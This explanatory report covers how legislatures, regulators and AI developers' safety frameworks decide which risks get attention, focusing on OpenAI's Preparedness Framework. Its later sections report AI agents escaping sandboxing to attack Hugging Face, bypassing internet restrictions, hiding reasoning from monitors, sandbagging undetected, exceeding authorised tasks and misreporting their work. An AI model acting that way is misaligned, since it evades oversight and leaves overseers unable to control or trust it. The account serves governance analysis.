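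Congress has no official category for AI hearings, so it publishes no total. Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025) lists four in one week of September 2025, in four committees or their subcommittees. They covered federal limits on state AI laws, chatbot harms, the state of AI and its effect on the economy, and AI in finance. None was mainly about catastrophic risk. That week may be unrepresentative, particularly because it came ten months before the Hugging Face attack.

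### State, British and European legislatures

Many American states have less time than Congress and stricter deadlines. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every second year. It passed an AI law in 2025. After the attack in July 2026, it could not pass another until January 2027 unless the governor, who sets the agenda for special sessions, called one. Colorado legislators passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems in May 2024, then disagreed about how to amend it. In August 2025, during a special session called over the state budget, they postponed the law's effective date to June 2026.

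Colorado also limits its gatekeepers through a constitutional amendment, approved by voters in 1988, that entitles every bill to a committee hearing and vote. Cox, Thad Kousser and Mathew McCubbins later found that this weakened the majority party's influence over what passed. The rule prevents a chair from killing an AI bill by never scheduling it, but it also makes committees spend time on bills with no chance of passing. Colorado normally limits each legislator to five bills a year, which reduces that burden.

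The UK House of Commons separates investigation from lawmaking more sharply than Congress does. Its select committees examine government departments and choose their own inquiries, while temporary committees examine most bills. Since 2010 MPs have elected most select committee chairs by secret ballot, which makes them less dependent on party leaders than chairs in Congress. In 2023 the science and technology committee published a report setting out twelve challenges for AI policy, without needing a bill or a minister's permission. Ministers normally reply to select committee reports within two months, but they don't have to act on them.

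The government controls most of the Commons' floor time. A private member's bill to create an AI regulator passed the House of Lords in May 2024 but lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election. Its sponsor, Lord Holmes, reintroduced it in 2025, but such a bill has little chance of becoming law without government support. British committees are therefore freer than American ones to study a neglected AI risk but have less power to turn their findings into law.

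Only the European Commission can formally propose most of the laws that the European Parliament considers. Parliament set up a special committee to study AI in 2020, but gave it no power over legislation. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, several standing committees claimed it. Party leaders settled the dispute in December by putting the consumer protection and civil liberties committees in joint charge and giving others a say on particular parts. Dragoș Tudorache, who had chaired the special committee, became one of the two lead negotiators. Settling the dispute took more than seven months, but it put an agreed group of legislators in charge of a single bill. Parliament approved the final law in March 2024.

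## How regulators decide which risks to work on

After legislators pass a law, a regulator has to decide what to do first. The EU's AI Act gave the European Commission a deadline of 2 May 2025 for a code of practice on general-purpose models, but did not specify which company the Commission should investigate first. Most regulators have both compulsory and optional work, and the same staff often do both.

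### What the law orders and what an agency may choose

Legislators can order an agency to write a rule by a certain date, inspect firms at fixed intervals or decide every application it receives. They usually let the agency choose which firms to investigate, what guidance to write and what to research. In the United States, a judge can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) judges have generally refused to review a decision not to enforce the law against someone. A refusal to write a rule falls between these two cases. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could not decline to regulate greenhouse gases for reasons unrelated to the Clean Air Act.

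A deadline can therefore draw staff away from a worse risk that has no deadline. In *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*, Morgenstern (1987), then head of the EPA's policy analysis office, described an agency with nine major statutes and too little money to meet all their goals. The statutes gave no guidance on which goals to drop, and nobody accepted the excuse that the agency had been working on something more important. GAO (1993), Congress's audit office, also reported that the EPA had often failed to meet its legal mandates. However, missing a deadline does not always have consequences. The Commission published its AI code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late.

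Legislators may have good reason to leave an agency little choice about which risks to work on. Morgenstern thought that Congress had come to distrust the EPA's priorities. An agency that is free to choose which AI risks to study can also drop one as soon as the government changes.

### How risk-based regulation works

For the work they can choose, many regulators use risk-based regulation, concentrating on the firms or activities that most threaten their objectives. When *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010) examined the method, it had spread through environmental, food and financial regulation in many countries, and UK law required all the country's regulators to use it.

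The regulator first decides what it is trying to protect and how much failure it will tolerate. It then assesses how much harm each firm's business could do, how likely that harm is, and how well the managers control it. It turns this assessment into a score. Some regulators use only high, medium and low, while the UK's financial regulator at the time had fifteen categories. The scores guide how many staff work on each firm and how often they visit. Finally, the regulator checks whether its work has reduced the risk, and reassesses.

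Suppose an AI regulator scores each product's potential harm and the likelihood of that harm from 1 to 5, then multiplies the two scores. A chatbot that advises hospital patients could cause a death but has careful managers, so it scores 5 × 2 = 10. A hiring tool that may discriminate scores 3 × 4 = 12, and a shop's recommendation system scores 1 × 3 = 3. The regulator inspects products twice a year if they score 10 or more, every two years if they score 5 to 9, and otherwise only after a complaint.

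Risk scores, like estimates of expected harm, leave out how easily a regulator can reduce the risk. In an example from Black and Baldwin, spending £5,000 on enforcement would remove 20 of the 90 units of risk from a disorganised company, but 60 of the 80 units from a well-organised one.

Black and Baldwin recommend assessing a firm's willingness to cooperate separately from its risk. If the regulator raised the risk scores of uncooperative firms, it would devote the most resources to the firms that were hardest to change. If it lowered them, firms could reduce the number of visits they received by resisting. A regulator can estimate how much risk a visit will remove only if it has seen many similar cases, and regulators of frontier AI rarely have.

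### What the scores can hide

The scores for the hospital chatbot and the hiring tool depend on the regulator's decision to rate discrimination 3 for harm and a death 5. If it had rated discrimination 2, the hiring tool would have scored 8 and received a quarter as many inspections, even with the same evidence about the tool. Baldwin and Black (2016), in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*, argue that choosing and ranking risks always involves such normative and political decisions.

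Scores can also hide uncertainty and self-interest. Some regulators compared old assessments with what happened later and found that their supervisors routinely overrated firms' management and controls by about 30 per cent. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) adds that divisions may exaggerate their risks to attract money, and that a regulator may label only as many risks "high" as it has the resources to manage.

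Most firms fall into the lower risk categories, which regulators examine least. Black and Baldwin divide low risks by whether they are inherently low or low only because they are well managed, and by whether they are stable. The AI examples in this table are invented.

| Why the risk is low | Stable | May change or accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| The activity cannot do intolerable harm | A tool that sorts office email | One small employer's use of a popular hiring model |
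| Good management controls a serious danger | A hospital chatbot whose answers nurses always check | A chatbot company that may cut its safety staff |

Regulators can easily miss risks that accumulate across many sources if they assess each source separately. One farm that washes a little effluent into a river does little damage, but thousands of farms can pollute it. A regulator that assesses each farm separately will see only low risks, and it has to assess the practice across all farms to see the large one. Similarly, a regulator that assesses employers one at a time could overlook a hiring model that rejects the same applicants at all of them.

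Financial regulators had this difficulty before the 2007–9 crisis, when they assessed individual banks but paid too little attention to risks across the system. Black and Baldwin attribute the failure to politics as well as scoring. The UK government was promoting "light touch" regulation, and the regulators said they would have met political hostility if they had restrained the banks.

When a regulator ranks firms by risk, it creates a record of which ones it decided to neglect. If a low-ranked firm then causes a disaster, the regulator will have trouble defending its decision, even if the evidence supported it at the time. The public expects protection from every danger, so officials may put resources into whatever is most politically sensitive instead of following their own ranking.

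Random inspection is a partial remedy. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms that it rates as low-risk, 100 of which are breaking the rules, and inspects 50 at random. It will find about five offenders on average, and the chance of finding none is below 1 per cent. If it finds far more than it expected, it knows that its scoring is wrong. Publicising the inspections can deter other firms from breaking the rules, and the regulator can tell critics that every firm had some chance of a visit. But if only one firm in the thousand is dangerous, the regulator has just a 5 per cent chance of finding it with 50 inspections.

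Blanc and Faure (2018), in *Smart Enforcement*, report the objection that inspectors should choose targets by risk, not at random. A regulator can combine the two approaches by reserving a small share of its visits for a random sample. In AI, random checks would suit the many companies that build products on frontier models better than the few that develop the models.

Regulators can keep up with changing risks by re-ranking them periodically, provided the interval is right. Black and Baldwin warn that annual reviews can waste effort on stable risks while responding too slowly to volatile ones. Canada's banking regulator asks supervisors to say whether each risk is rising or falling, and over what period. An AI regulator could reassess a product whenever its developer replaced the underlying model, since a yearly review might miss several replacements. Neither re-ranking nor random inspection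 can determine how serious discrimination is compared with a death, but the regulator can publish the weights it uses so that others can challenge them.

### "Unfinished Business" at the EPA

In a 1987 report, *Unfinished Business*, the EPA compared its priorities with its own experts' view of the risks. According to Morgenstern, whose office published the report, officials divided the agency's field into 31 problem areas, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned hazardous waste sites. About 75 managers and experts from all the agency's programmes spent roughly nine months assessing them.

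They worked in four groups, each of which ranked the problems by one type of risk: cancer, other health risks, ecological damage, or "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damage to materials. They did not combine the rankings, because that would have meant deciding how many birds or buildings were worth a human illness. They judged the risk that remained with existing controls in place, and ignored how easily the agency could reduce it. They also did not consider whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily or whether it was distributed fairly.

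The experts relied on judgement more than they had expected. For example, they had reasonably good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category. They could not tell whether the 30 were a small part of the problem or the worst of it. Many of the scientists were uncomfortable guessing like this at first, but by the end the participants were confident in the rankings.

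No problem ranked relatively high for all four types of risk, and none ranked low for all four. The table compares some of the results with the EPA's effort and with national opinion polls, whose categories differ slightly from the agency's.

| Problem | Experts' ranking | EPA effort | Public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | Low | Low |
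| Worker exposure to chemicals | High for health | Low | Medium |
| Accidental releases of toxic chemicals | Relatively high | Low | High |
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings, though the public worried about chemical accidents and the EPA did little about them. The law may explain part of the pattern. GAO reviewed the findings and pointed out that the EPA's authority came from a dozen or so statutes with differing standards, which gave it little freedom to rank risks across its whole field. Public alarm had shaped some of that law. After the scandal at Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump, Congress created the hazardous waste programme in 1980 and gave the EPA a legal duty to act.

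Some problems ranked as low risks because the EPA had already spent heavily on them, and they might have grown if it had stopped. The gap between effort and risk therefore does not prove that the agency was wasting money. Morgenstern admitted that nobody had compared what each programme could achieve, but he suspected that money would do more good on the neglected problems, because the first steps, such as research and public education, tend to be the most cost-effective. That is plausible for a problem that has received almost nothing, but the study did not test it.

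William Reilly, who became head of the agency in 1989, asked EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the study, and the board set up a committee of 39 scientists and other experts. Its report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), recommended giving ecological risks as much weight as risks to health, which was a judgement about values as well as science. Whether anyone knew enough to set priorities by comparing risks was still an open question in the agency's magazine, EPA Journal (1991).

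### Urgency at the Federal Aviation Administration

The EPA's experts had months to compare problems, but agencies often face new ones while still working on the old. *Competition and Beyond* (Sullivan, 2010) examines how this affected airline safety rules at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). According to a summary by Sullivan's university (HKUST, 2011), the study used docket numbers to trace rules from proposal to final version, and compared the rules with accidents and incidents between 1983 and 2000. It separated problems with people from problems with aircraft and other non-human causes.

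When the FAA was looking for solutions and proposing rules, a growing number of problems with people drew its attention towards rules about people and away from rules about aircraft, and vice versa. Later, when it was finalising rules, the total flow of new problems mattered more. New problems raised the likelihood that the FAA would finalise rules by 4.4 per cent, but which rules it finished was not significantly related to their importance. Under pressure, it favoured less complex rules, such as those that involved fewer interest groups.

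The effect was stronger when the airline industry was performing badly. Sullivan suggests that the agency had a greater need at those times to show the public it was working on safety. A less political explanation is that simple rules are quicker to finish. Finishing them may also be sensible if they are already overdue. The FAA was slow throughout this period, and the GAO's 2001 review *Aviation Rulemaking* found that the FAA's reforms had not sped up its rulemaking.

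An AI regulator could respond to an incident in the same way. After a cyberattack by AI agents, it might quickly issue a nearly finished rule on labelling AI-generated images because the rule on agents would take two more years. The FAA's experience is only a rough guide because the FAA has a long record of accidents and supervises a mature industry.

### Breyer's criticism and the case for public concern

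Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, used such gaps between risk and effort to argue for reform in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He complained of "random agenda selection", meaning that history, politics and public alarm did more than any comparison of risks to decide which dangers agencies took up. He also accused agencies of tunnel vision, or pursuing one risk until further effort achieved almost nothing. In one lawsuit over a toxic waste site, the parties disputed spending $9.3 million to make soil safe for children to eat on 245 days a year instead of 70, although no children lived or played there.

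Breyer described a cycle in which public fear leads Congress to write rigid laws, agencies apply them to uncertain science, and the results make the public more fearful. He proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with the authority to compare risks and move resources across agencies. The main objection is that the group would need some protection from politics, so people who disagreed with its priorities would have few ways to change them.

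The EPA's effort roughly followed public concern, so it was not quite random. Whether that was a fault depends on what the public was responding to. The psychologist Paul Slovic reported in 1987 that ordinary people judge a risk not only by expected deaths but also by whether it is dreaded, voluntary, well understood or a threat to future generations. The EPA's experts had deliberately left out most of these factors.

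A national total can also hide unfairness. If 500 people near a waste site each have a one in 1,000 chance of cancer from it, the site will cause half a case on average. A chemical that gives 100 million people a one in a million chance will cause 100 cases. An agency that ranks risks by total cases will choose the chemical, but each of the 500 neighbours faces a thousand times the risk of a person exposed to the chemical, and may have had no say in it. The neighbours have a reasonable claim to the agency's attention even though the site causes fewer cases.

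The public is less reliable at estimating how likely a harm is, because of availability bias. An AI regulator could use surveys and public consultation to decide how much weight to give privacy, discrimination or loss of control, and then ask specialists how likely each harm is. The two questions overlap, since specialists have values of their own and the people affected by a system often know things about it that specialists don't.

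### The mandates of four AI bodies

The EU AI Office has a broad mandate over general-purpose models. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The code of practice gives companies a shorter list of risks to start from. The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to most research and testing before a model reaches the market. National authorities supervise most high-risk uses, such as hiring tools.

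Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. The office may hold a structured dialogue with a company before sending it a formal request for information. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, but the Act does not require the Commission to publish it. Companies are therefore likely to learn the office's enforcement priorities before the public does.

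The UK AI Security Institute has no such powers. It is a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on developers' cooperation to test their models before release. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. The government listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's founding document in 2023 had included biased outputs among the subjects it would evaluate.

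The institute continued to cover loss of control after its name changed. Its May 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems and methods for keeping AI under human control. The government said it wanted the institute to concentrate on the most serious risks, but the announcement did not compare bias with the risks that remained. Dropping bias is easier to defend if other bodies cover it. The UK's data protection and equality regulators have powers over some kinds of discrimination by AI, though neither specialises in testing frontier models.

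The US government made a similar change in June 2025, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In his statement, Lutnick told it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' AI. He did not rank the risks or name discrimination, job losses or loss of control.

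The word "demonstrable" favours risks a laboratory can already show. A test can measure whether a model helps someone hack a computer, but it is much harder to demonstrate what a future model might do if people could no longer correct it. In practice, the centre has had some room to look ahead. In January 2026 it asked the public for information about the security of AI agents, six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

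The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), whose inquiry into AI companies Reuters reported in September 2026, approaches AI as a consumer protection and competition agency. Its main consumer law prohibits deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC could therefore act against a company that made false promises about its model's safety, or whose chatbot harmed children. Its powers are less suited to a danger such as loss of control over AI, unless it can connect the danger to injured consumers or a misleading claim.

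The FTC's commissioners decide which cases to bring. Its law-enforcement investigations are normally confidential, and it has no general duty to explain why it never opened one. It can be more open when it studies an industry. In September 2025 it named seven companies it was ordering to provide information about companion chatbots, and said what it wanted to know about the chatbots' effects on children. The White House also influences the FTC's choices. In July 2025 the administration told the FTC in its AI Action Plan to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, and published its reasons.

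## How AI companies' safety frameworks select risks for senior decision

A developer usually tests a frontier model well before any regulator sees it, so the developer's own rules determine which results reach someone who can delay the release. Large AI developers publish these rules in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they look for and what they do when they find them.

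The frameworks follow roughly the same sequence. The company chooses a few risk domains, such as biological weapons, sets one or more capability thresholds in each, and tests its models against them. If a model crosses a threshold, staff report this to named decision-makers, who decide what safeguards the model needs and whether the company can release it. The company records the decision and usually publishes part of the record. A risk outside the chosen domains has no threshold to cross, so it reaches the decision-makers only if someone raises it another way.

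### How OpenAI chooses its risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of a policy that the company first published in 2023. OpenAI defines severe harm in it as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks a risk closely only if the risk is:

1. plausible, with an identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm
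2. measurable, so that tests of a model's abilities closely track the potential for that harm
3. severe, as defined above
4. net new, meaning that nobody could cause the same harm at the same scale or cost with the tools available in 2021
5. instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once or that no feasible measure could prevent it from following

A risk has to meet all five criteria. OpenAI found three that do, and set two thresholds for each.

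| Tracked category | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological one without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
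| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong research engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

OpenAI studies five more risks, which it calls "research categories", but does not yet track them. They are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats. Some of them still affect decisions. For example, if OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity and finds that it can undermine safeguards, the company has to show that its safeguards would work anyway.

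In 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its safety framework. It said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The company now relies on rules against using its products for political campaigning and on investigations of influence operations. Fortune (2025) reported that the new framework as a whole divided AI safety and security experts, some of whom praised its clearer categories.

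### Three risks against the criteria

AI-assisted cyberattacks meet the criteria for selection fairly easily. Attackers who shut down power grids could cause enormous losses within hours, and testers can check whether a model breaks into practice systems. The capability is also new, since in 2021 no tool could plan and run a whole attack on a well-defended target by itself.

Manipulation is a less clear case. Researchers can measure how far a model shifts people's opinions in an experiment, but the harm from a swayed election has no obvious measure in deaths or dollars. Propaganda is an old problem, though few campaigns in 2021 could have afforded a personal conversation with each of ten million voters. Manipulation arguably meets the fifth criterion, since a country can seldom rerun an election. Whether it qualifies therefore depends mainly on the definition of severe harm, which covers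 injury and economic damage but not damage to democratic institutions.

Gradual job loss could be severe even under OpenAI's definition. Americans earn more than $10 trillion a year in wages, so a lasting fall of 3 per cent would cost workers over $300 billion a year, although gains to employers and customers would offset some of that loss. But job loss fails the measurability criterion, because a test can show that a model does an accountant's tasks, but the number of accountants who lose their jobs also depends on employers, prices and law. It probably fails the fifth criterion too, because the harm is gradual and governments can retrain or compensate the people affected. Job loss could therefore build up over many releases without any rule requiring OpenAI's leaders to consider it.

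### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can follow these tests with "deep dives", such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model. To estimate what a determined attacker could achieve, it tests a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds.

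The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for more evidence. It also reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and can do so without the group. The board's safety committee can review the decision and demand information, and the board can reverse the decision. Only the chief executive (or the designated person) and the board can therefore stop a release. Employees can request a summary of the results and report suspected violations.

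This arrangement makes one person clearly responsible, but that person also answers for the company's revenue and competitive position. Under the framework, OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, provided that OpenAI says publicly that it is doing so, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and stays more protective than the competitor.

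The quality of the decision depends on the staff who prepare the evidence, and it is somewhat unclear how OpenAI organises them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU code

Other developers use a similar sequence but choose different risks. The table compares OpenAI's list with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version effective February 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version), and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

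| Risk | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Specified risk |
| Cyberattack | Threshold | No formal threshold | Threshold | Specified risk |
| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| Models evading human control | Research category | Threshold for sabotage | Exploratory threshold | Specified risk |
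| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | No formal threshold | Threshold | Specified risk |
| Gradual job loss | None | None | None | Only if the company identifies it |

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions, and the board receives the company's risk reports. The 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and the company no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests meant to flag a model before it reaches a "critical capability level", and internal safety councils review the company's response.

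The EU code leaves companies less choice about which risks to start with. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that meet the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk. Job losses could come up in that search, but the company would decide whether they qualified. METR (2025) provides a template for such frameworks, with sections on who is responsible for each risk and what resources they get. The EU AI Office receives companies' reports on their models and, unlike the Safety Advisory Group, is part of a body that can order a model off the European market.

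The code and California's SB 53 have already changed what OpenAI assesses. To comply with them, the company wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026, which lists the same four risks as the code and uses a much lower bar for severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Manipulation is therefore back on one of OpenAI's lists. The company sets three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, which it considers better suited to monitoring after release, even though the code asks for measurable tiers for all four. Google DeepMind has written a threshold for manipulation, though it is harder to show that a laboratory test predicts harm to an election.

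### Whether the July incident fell in a tracked category

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, so their hacking ability fell in a tracked category. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecurityBrief Asia quotes OpenAI as saying it had already rated that model High. OpenAI says another was a more capable unreleased model.

The agents used this ability mostly in ways that fall under the research categories. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. This behaviour is close to the categories of long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. The damage was also far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

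OpenAI had foreseen much of this. In its April 2025 framework, it warned that a model combining High cyber ability with long-range autonomy might evade monitoring or escape sandboxing, which isolates a model from other systems. It required safeguards against misaligned models, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, before any large-scale internal deployment at the High level. It did not specify whether a research evaluation with many agents counted as such a deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company admitted it had never monitored the model that escaped.

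A longer list of risks would therefore have made little difference in July, because a threshold had already been crossed and the failure came later. Testing added to the danger, because the company removes some of the refusals that normally restrain a model in order to measure what attackers could achieve. A test for dangerous cyber ability thus needs especially strong isolation.

On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It also made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 per cent more computing, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the urgency to the July incident and early evidence about a coming model called Astra. By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the new framework.

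### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Acting on "cannot rule out" is cautious because the company prepares safeguards before it has proof that it needs them.

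OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the Astra model scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to receive that rating.

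OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Between the warning and the release, it had paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It had also strengthened the model's refusals and limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran a test based on the July incident, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none.

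Escalation led to a delay and tighter safeguards, and OpenAI concluded that these reduced the risk enough. Outsiders have trouble checking that conclusion. In 2025 the company had committed to halting development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards such a model needed, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It did not halt all work on Astra, and it released the model apparently without publishing the update. It also did not say in *Path to Astra* what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or who had made the final decision.

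OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could also do badly on purpose without being detected when testers told it to. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the tests were mostly adversarial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results could be right, because the institute and OpenAI tested different behaviour.

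OpenAI also rated its next specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical, and released it to a small group of vetted customers in November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. So far, a Critical rating has determined who can use a model's most dangerous abilities but has not prevented a model's release.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because of the model's behaviour. It cited no newly crossed threshold. In some tests, the model went beyond its authorised tasks without asking, or did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work.

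Senior people can stop a release over a problem that their company's safety framework does not track. OpenAI had created a separate route for such problems by September, when it described an alignment test that could block a model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also includes alignment testing in its steps for internal deployment.

The timing may also have affected the decision. On 20 September, eight days before the decision became public, another OpenAI model had bypassed its internet restrictions during training. The company's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours, Mint reports. OpenAI's leaders were already dealing with that incident when they considered GPT-6.1 Astra. They might have made the same decision without the earlier incident, but outsiders cannot tell without a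 written threshold.

### What a short list leaves out

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. For example, few people doubt that nuclear weapons could cause severe harm, but OpenAI moved them to its research categories because it could not fully study the risk without access to classified information. A measurement requirement can therefore exclude a risk because the company cannot fully test for it, even if the danger has not changed.

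The objection is weaker for slow harms. AI self-improvement might unfold over months, but OpenAI tracks it because the result could be irremediable. The fifth criterion excludes only harms that are both gradual and fixable, and giving those less urgent attention makes some sense. But a harm that governments could fix in principle may become much harder to fix after years of neglect, and the framework sets no deadline for checking whether this has happened with job losses or manipulation.

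Unforeseen risks are even harder to plan for, because nobody can write a threshold for a danger they have not thought of. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included a separate effort to look for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version relies on general risk assessment, periodic reviews and a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. In November 2026 OpenAI began having four organisations assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These outsiders could notice a problem missing from the company's list if their agreed scope is wide enough.

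OpenAI defends its short list by arguing that a high bar gives the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. It also releases models more often than it used to, so it needs tests it can repeat quickly. If the Safety Advisory Group had 40 hours to review a release, it could spend more than 13 hours on each of three risks, but only 1 hour and 40 minutes on each of the 24 categories that Saeri and colleagues used. The shorter reviews might be too superficial to catch a sandbagging model.

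That is a good reason to limit how many risks get a full review before each release, but companies could review slow risks on a fixed schedule instead. Suppose each new model adds a tenth of a percentage point to unemployment. No single model would cross a threshold of half a point, but a review after the fifth could show that their combined effect had reached it. OpenAI has committed to reassessing its *Frontier Governance Framework* at least once a year, considering factors such as changes in law, model capabilities and industry practice. It could add the combined effects of its past releases to that review without lengthening the list of risks it tests before each release.

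## How corporate boards divide their agenda

OpenAI's directors can reverse a release that the chief executive has approved, but only if somebody tells them about a problem in time. Most directors of large companies work part-time and meet a few times a year. They learn nearly everything they know about the managers they supervise from those managers.

### Who decides what directors discuss

The chair usually settles the agenda with the chief executive, often starting from a draft based on the previous year's calendar. The law or stock exchange rules require some items every year, such as the accounts and executives' pay. Managers propose most of the others, write the papers and send them out several days before the meeting. A new risk therefore gets onto the agenda only if a manager is willing to write about it or a director already knows enough to ask about it.

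Even then, the discussion may be short. Suppose eight directors hold a four-hour meeting with six items of equal length, one of them on AI safety. If the head of research spends 25 of the 40 minutes presenting, 15 minutes remain for questions and answers, or less than two minutes per director.

Boards save time by giving detailed work to committees, usually of three to five directors. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have committees for audit, pay and director nominations. The audit committee must also discuss how the company assesses and manages risk, so it often ends up handling AI. Its members tend to know accounting better than machine learning, and may judge a dangerous model by whether staff followed procedure. A committee can read test results that the full board has no time for, but the other directors then depend on the committee's report, which is itself based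 on a summary from management.

Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and from experts.

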